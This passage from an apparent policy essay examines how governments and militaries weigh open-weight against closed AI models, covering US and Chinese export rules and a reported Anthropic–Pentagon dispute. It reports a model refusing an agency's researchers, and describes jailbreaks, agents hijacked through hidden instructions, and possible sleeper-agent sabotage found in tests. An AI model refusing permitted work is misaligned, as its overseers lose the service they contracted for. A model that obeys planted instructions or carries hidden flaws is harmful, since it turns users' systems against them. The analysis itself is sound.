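The proposal would also give a laboratory that doesn't want to publish its model a reason to welcome an evaluation that finds the model dangerous. Evaluators would therefore need enough access to check claims that a model is too dangerous to release, as well as claims that it is safe. A laboratory could decline the safe harbor if it expected to lose more from the releases than it would gain from cooperating.

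## How governments and armed forces choose between open and closed models

A government that regulates AI companies may also promote them abroad and buy their models for its armed forces. It wants foreigners to build on its country's technology, its companies to make money, and rival armed forces to go without the best models. It also wants its own armed forces to have models that no supplier can switch off. A release policy that helps with one of these aims often hurts another.

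| What the government wants | If developers publish weights | If developers sell hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Influence abroad | Anyone can build on the model, even in countries that distrust the government | Only customers who can pay, and whom the government allows, can use it |
| A profitable industry at home | Firms that use AI pay less, but developers earn less | Developers earn more, but other firms pay more |
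| Denial to rivals | Rival armies can download the model | Rivals have to steal, distil or rebuild it |
| A secure supply for its own army | The army can keep running its own copy | The army depends on the developer unless it gets a private copy |

A government's aim of gaining influence abroad conflicts most directly with its aim of denying models to rivals. A foreign ministry that worries about losing access will prefer a model it can download, so a government wins that ministry's trust by giving up control of the model. American officials still have that control over closed models. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, says that in June 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them 18 days later. Such controls can keep a model from a rival, but they also give allies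 a reason to look for a model that the US government can't take away.

### From the NTIA report to the AI Action Plan

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, studied whether the United States should restrict open weights. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of its report, noted that many American open models were better than most closed models built elsewhere. China could use the American models for military work such as recognising targets, and would need fewer of the advanced chips that Washington was trying to keep from it. But foreign developers who built on American models would have less reason to adopt Chinese ones.

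NTIA called the added military risk from open models "unknown" and concluded that the marginal risks did not justify restrictions, according to investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*. The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and encouraged open models, arguing that they had "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards in business and research. Rogin and Frankel quote this passage in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*.

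Progress by Chinese developers strengthened the case for publishing American models. Hedlin (2026) pointed out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that by September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. A rival army with a good substitute at home gains little from an American release, and the release might still win users in other countries. An army without good models at home, such as North Korea's, would still gain from a release by either country.

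### The argument in Washington over Chinese models

Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. According to Rogin and Frankel, its score of 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about a dozen tests, was three points below that of the best closed American model at the time.

American firms were already using Chinese models heavily. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60 per cent of the tokens Americans sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. The 60 per cent figure leaves out models that firms run on their own computers. It may also overstate the share in ordinary companies, since OpenRouter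 attracts developers who shop around.

Rogin and Frankel report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Kratsios, the science adviser, favoured harsher measures, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was more sympathetic to keeping Chinese models available. One proposal was to use the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which Americans can't export certain goods without a licence. In April a House committee wanted the Commerce Department to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for distilling American models, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In July Bessent wrote that listings were "on the table".

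Adding a company to the US Entity List mainly makes it harder for the company to buy American chips. It does not stop anyone from downloading the company's models. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in January 2025, and Zhipu went on to publish some of the best open-weight models in the world.

Under an executive order of 2 June, the White House designed a voluntary framework for testing the most powerful models before release. People familiar with the framework told CNN in August that it would leave out open models "at least for now", and officials said they were not preparing a ban on Chinese open models. The framework would therefore cover only closed models, which developers can still correct after release, even though open models cannot be recalled.

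Chinese companies would have little reason to submit their models to an American review, but officials can test a model without the developer's cooperation once its weights are public. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department publish an assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release. By June 2026 the department had published three, all weeks or months late.

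Congress preferred to promote American alternatives. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, would encourage the use of American open models and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries". *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called this a double standard. It is a double standard, but a government that thinks the risks depend on who trained the model has a reason to treat models differently.

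On 20 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's China committee published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The committees recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also wanted a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and lawful access to leading American models for training.

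| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Restricts exports to the companies named | Zhipu listed in January 2025; Bessent threatened more listings in July 2026 |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary review before release | Covered closed models only, as of August 2026 |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promotes American open models and publicises the risks of rivals' models | Advanced in Congress on 1 September 2026 |
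| Federal ban on DeepSeek | Keeps DeepSeek out of civilian agencies' systems | Government order, made public in October 2026 |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems | Extends the DeepSeek ban | Recommended by the committees in November 2026 |
| Rule on overseas data centres | Requires permission to rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

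In November the committees were still asking Washington to penalize distillation, so Bessent's threat apparently had little effect. The Leadership Act needed further votes after September, and it is unclear whether it has advanced since.

The data-centre rule may have the largest effect on open models. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips in other countries, according to an analyst quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to those chips. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already late. Operators who were renting out computing when the rule began have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so the full effect isn't yet visible.

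If the rule works, it will delay both Chinese armed forces and American start-ups, because they use the same models. That makes an American substitute more urgent, and Uren thought the proposal to build one was the committees' best idea.

### China's support for open models and its limits

The Chinese government has encouraged openness more consistently. According to the House committees, the State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy have described combining cheap technology exports with ways of locking users in. The committees are hostile to China, but President Xi has said something similar in public, in milder terms. The day after Moonshot published Kimi K3, he told a conference in Shanghai that China should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source.

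Open release suits China because many foreigners distrust Chinese companies, and they can run open models without sending any data to China. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that Chinese companies gave up revenue to win users' trust and worldwide adoption. The House committees add that leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and depend on state funds and subsidised computing. They also say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

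In the Shanghai speech Xi also warned about how AI was advancing, according to The Wire China. On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code and training methods of a model that passes any of three thresholds, as ChinaTalk reads the draft:

- It took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single calculations) to train.
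- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

Chinese developers' largest training runs have used about a fifth of the computing set by the first threshold. Four of their models, including Kimi K3, already pass the second threshold, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The ranking test is the vaguest, because a model might qualify by reaching the top ten of one narrow list.

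Developers could respond by keeping models just under 2 trillion parameters, or by publishing quickly, since the draft exempts technology that is already public. Kimi K3's weights would therefore stay available, but Moonshot might need a licence to publish a successor.

The ministry may not intend to stop open releases. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that exports involving open-source AI would get streamlined procedures such as automatic licences. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says the controls would not cover access through APIs and apps. A ministry spokesperson justified the proposal by citing the risk that malicious groups would use advanced models to attack critical infrastructure, which American critics of open weights also fear.

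Even an automatic licence would give the government a record of what companies publish, and officials could later stop granting it automatically. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, which the ministry had never before required under draft rules. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final rules appear, nobody can say how often officials would refuse a licence.

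If officials did refuse, foreign users would keep the models they had but miss later ones. For example, if a company abroad had built its products on Kimi K3 and open models from elsewhere overtook it after a year, the company would have about a year to switch. A customer of a hosted service can lose access overnight. The Chinese government therefore still has some power over users of downloaded models, but that power is weaker and takes longer to have an effect.

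### Why armies want models on their own networks

Classified military networks don't connect to the public internet, so an analyst on one can't send questions to a company's servers. An agency can ask the company to install a closed model inside the network, or download an open-weight model and install it itself. With either option, the questions stay inside the network, but the developer keeps different powers in each case.

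| Arrangement | Can the developer switch the model off? | Can the developer change the model? | Who can train away its refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted on the developer's servers | Yes | Yes | The developer |
| Closed model on a classified network | Not directly, but it can stop supplying new versions | Only through updates | The developer |
| Open weights on a classified network | No | No | The agency |

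On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He ordered them to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that soldiers depend on. Agencies must also buy from several suppliers and end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Waivers can last up to a year.

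The memorandum allows agencies to adapt "commercial or open-source" technology but doesn't mention weights or require open models. Agencies can get assurance against developer interference "through contractual clauses or other means", so a company with a closed model could comply by agreeing to such a clause. Open weights would give a technical guarantee instead, because the developer has no connection through which to interfere.

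Taken alone, the clause about interference would allow even a Chinese open-weight model, since a developer such as Moonshot can't switch off a copy running on an American network. The objection to such a model is that its developer could have shaped its behaviour before publishing it. The memorandum addresses this separately by requiring agencies to test whether systems are reliable and controllable.

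### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A commentary from Fudan University cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that links the clause about interference to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put leading AI models on American classified networks. In 2025 it was one of four companies to win Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each.

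Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute early in 2026 over how the Pentagon could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it asked for two exceptions, for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes the limits more broadly, saying Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development.

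On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Military contractors then had reason to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon.

In August a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under one of the two laws was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe explains the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers'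 questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority found it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse during active operations. It also held that the government did not need to show malice, and the dissenting judge disagreed.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was installed. The majority considered it a sufficient risk that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic had also resolved the refusals in question. On this reasoning, any company that trains and updates a closed model for the Pentagon seems to pose some risk, and the Pentagon can decide which risks to act on.

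Anthropic has challenged the ruling. In October, 17 former national security officials supported the challenge, arguing that Hegseth announced his decision before completing the review the law requires. They also warned that companies would hesitate to set safety limits if those limits could get them excluded, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 20 November Michael said Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

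Both sides can find support in the Pentagon's experience with Anthropic. American forces used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, so Anthropic did not cut them off during the fighting. But the Pentagon found it hard to leave. In September, officials were planning to move the last classified work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That was seven months after the designation, and a military that lost its main model without warning during a war might not have that long.

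The Pentagon responded mainly by adding suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies to avoid what it called "AI vendor lock", according to OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies*. Two of them, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, were included to supply open models. Nvidia would provide its Nemotron models, but Reflection AI had not yet released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. In June the software company Palantir announced a Nemotron-based system that lets agencies run and control open models in their own environments.

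Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon less if they share objections. If each of three companies had a 10 per cent chance of refusing a particular operation, and their decisions were independent, all three would refuse one time in a thousand. But several of the new suppliers also said that their technology would not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and OpenAI amended its contract to bar domestic surveillance. Other suppliers might therefore refuse the same operations as Anthropic. An open-weight model is the only alternative whose developer cannot refuse an operation.

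### How much open models have helped foreign armies

The best-known case of an army using a rival country's open model comes from China. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Despite the terms of Meta's licence, they had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions and help with intelligence work.

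ChatBIT probably added little to Chinese military power. The evidence for it is a research paper rather than a system in service, and its base model was small even by the standards of the time. Llama's indirect help to the PLA may have been greater. NTIA's report cites evidence that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's design and training process to build models that performed about as well as Llama. If so, open American models helped Chinese companies more than they directly helped the PLA, which benefited later through those companies.

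The PLA has since turned to Chinese models. Remler cites procurement records showing that it increasingly uses models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and that at least some units have started using them for intelligence. Beihang University, which does research for the PLA, has filed patents that use DeepSeek to help swarms of drones make decisions. These patents and purchases show interest in the models but not whether they have produced results. Remler thinks the models are good enough for intelligence analysis and planning but not for wider use, because weapons can't carry the necessary computers, jamming disrupts networks, and commanders don't yet trust the output.

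Publishing the weights of Chinese models probably makes little difference to the PLA. China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and Remler argues that no Chinese company could refuse the party's requests. The PLA could therefore expect to get DeepSeek's models even if the company kept them closed. Open release saves the PLA paperwork and lets any unit experiment without a contract.

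Claude, a closed model, reportedly helped with targeting that enabled the United States to strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of its campaign. An army on good terms with a leading developer can get this capability without published weights, though it may want them for independence. Open release most benefits armed forces and armed groups with no such developer at home. Remler names Russia, Iran and North Korea among those that stand to benefit, but there is little public evidence of how much they have gained.

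### What tests of Chinese models have found

American government tests have found serious weaknesses in Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. An attacker could hijack an agent by hiding such instructions in an e-mail or web page that the agent reads.

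Hijacking is much more worrying to an army than jailbreaking, because it lets an outsider turn the army's own system against it. A jailbreak lets the user misuse the model, and an army mostly trusts its own analysts. An army might even prefer a model that seldom refuses, since refusals were part of the Pentagon's case against Claude.

Other safeguards can reduce the risk of hijacking. Suppose an enemy plants 1,000 malicious instructions in documents that an army's agent will read. An American model follows 10 of them and a Chinese one follows 120. If the army adds a filter that stops nine out of ten malicious instructions, the figures fall to 1 and 12, so the Chinese model with the filter is about as safe as the American one without it. Even with the filter, neither model is safe enough for a task such as sending orders, where a single successful attack would be a disaster.

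There is less evidence of deliberate sabotage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Rogin and Frankel that there was "a potential for sleeper agents", meaning flaws that stay hidden until something triggers them, but he did not point to a known case. The House committees warned that ordinary evaluations might miss such problems. Uren found this "a bit handwavy", since one could say the same of any AI system. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. This evidence is more specific, but the behavior could come from patterns in the training data or from intent.

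Bias is easier to demonstrate. Chinese rules require public AI services to reflect "socialist core values", and Remler says that a locally run copy of DeepSeek still carries the Chinese Communist Party's views. This matters little for scheduling an army's repairs but a good deal for summarising the politics of Taiwan. Further training can reduce the bias, but an analyst would need a way to check that it had worked.

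Remler accepts that running a Chinese model locally denies its developer access, but he thinks that the model's built-in weaknesses remain and that widespread use creates dependence. Some companies already take precautions. The food delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that it treats all output from such models as untrusted and checks the model files against cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint. A matching hash proves that the file hasn't changed since publication, but it can't reveal a flaw that was there from the start.

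A country that keeps a rival's model out of its own systems can still be attacked with it. Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered break-ins in late September and early October 2026. According to the House committees, public reports said the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

### A rival's model or a supplier who can refuse

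A defence ministry can compare the risk of losing a supplier with the value it would give up by using a weaker model. Suppose a closed domestic model is worth 100 a year to it, and an open-weight model that it runs itself is worth 80. If the supplier withdraws, the ministry needs half a year to replace the closed model and loses 50. It could instead pay 5 a year to keep the open model ready, and lose only 10 by using it during that half year.

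| Chance that the supplier withdraws in a year | Closed model only | Open model only | Closed model with open standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5 | 80 | 94.5 |
| 20% | 90 | 80 | 93 |
| 50% | 75 | 80 | 90 |

The standby is worth paying for if the chance of withdrawal is above 12.5 per cent. If a dispute is most likely in wartime, when the model is worth three times as much, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent. With these numbers, relying on the open model alone is never the best choice, but it might be if the closed model's lead were smaller.

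The ministry should probably not choose a rival's model as its standby, even if that model is the best available, because it would need the standby most in a crisis, possibly one with the country whose company trained it. With a 20 per cent chance of withdrawal, choosing a domestic open model worth 70 instead of 80 would leave the ministry only about 1 a year worse off, and it would not have to worry about hidden flaws. The need for a domestic standby is a better military argument for American open-weight models than the hope of winning back the world's developers.

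Most countries have no leading AI developer. Their armies can rent a closed American model, which Washington might restrict, or download a Chinese one, whose successors Beijing might restrict. They could also run an American or European open-weight model that is somewhat weaker but that neither government can take back. Any of these would do for sorting supply requests. But an army would be unwise to rely on a Chinese model alone to read intelligence about China, or on an American model alone to read intelligence about the United States.
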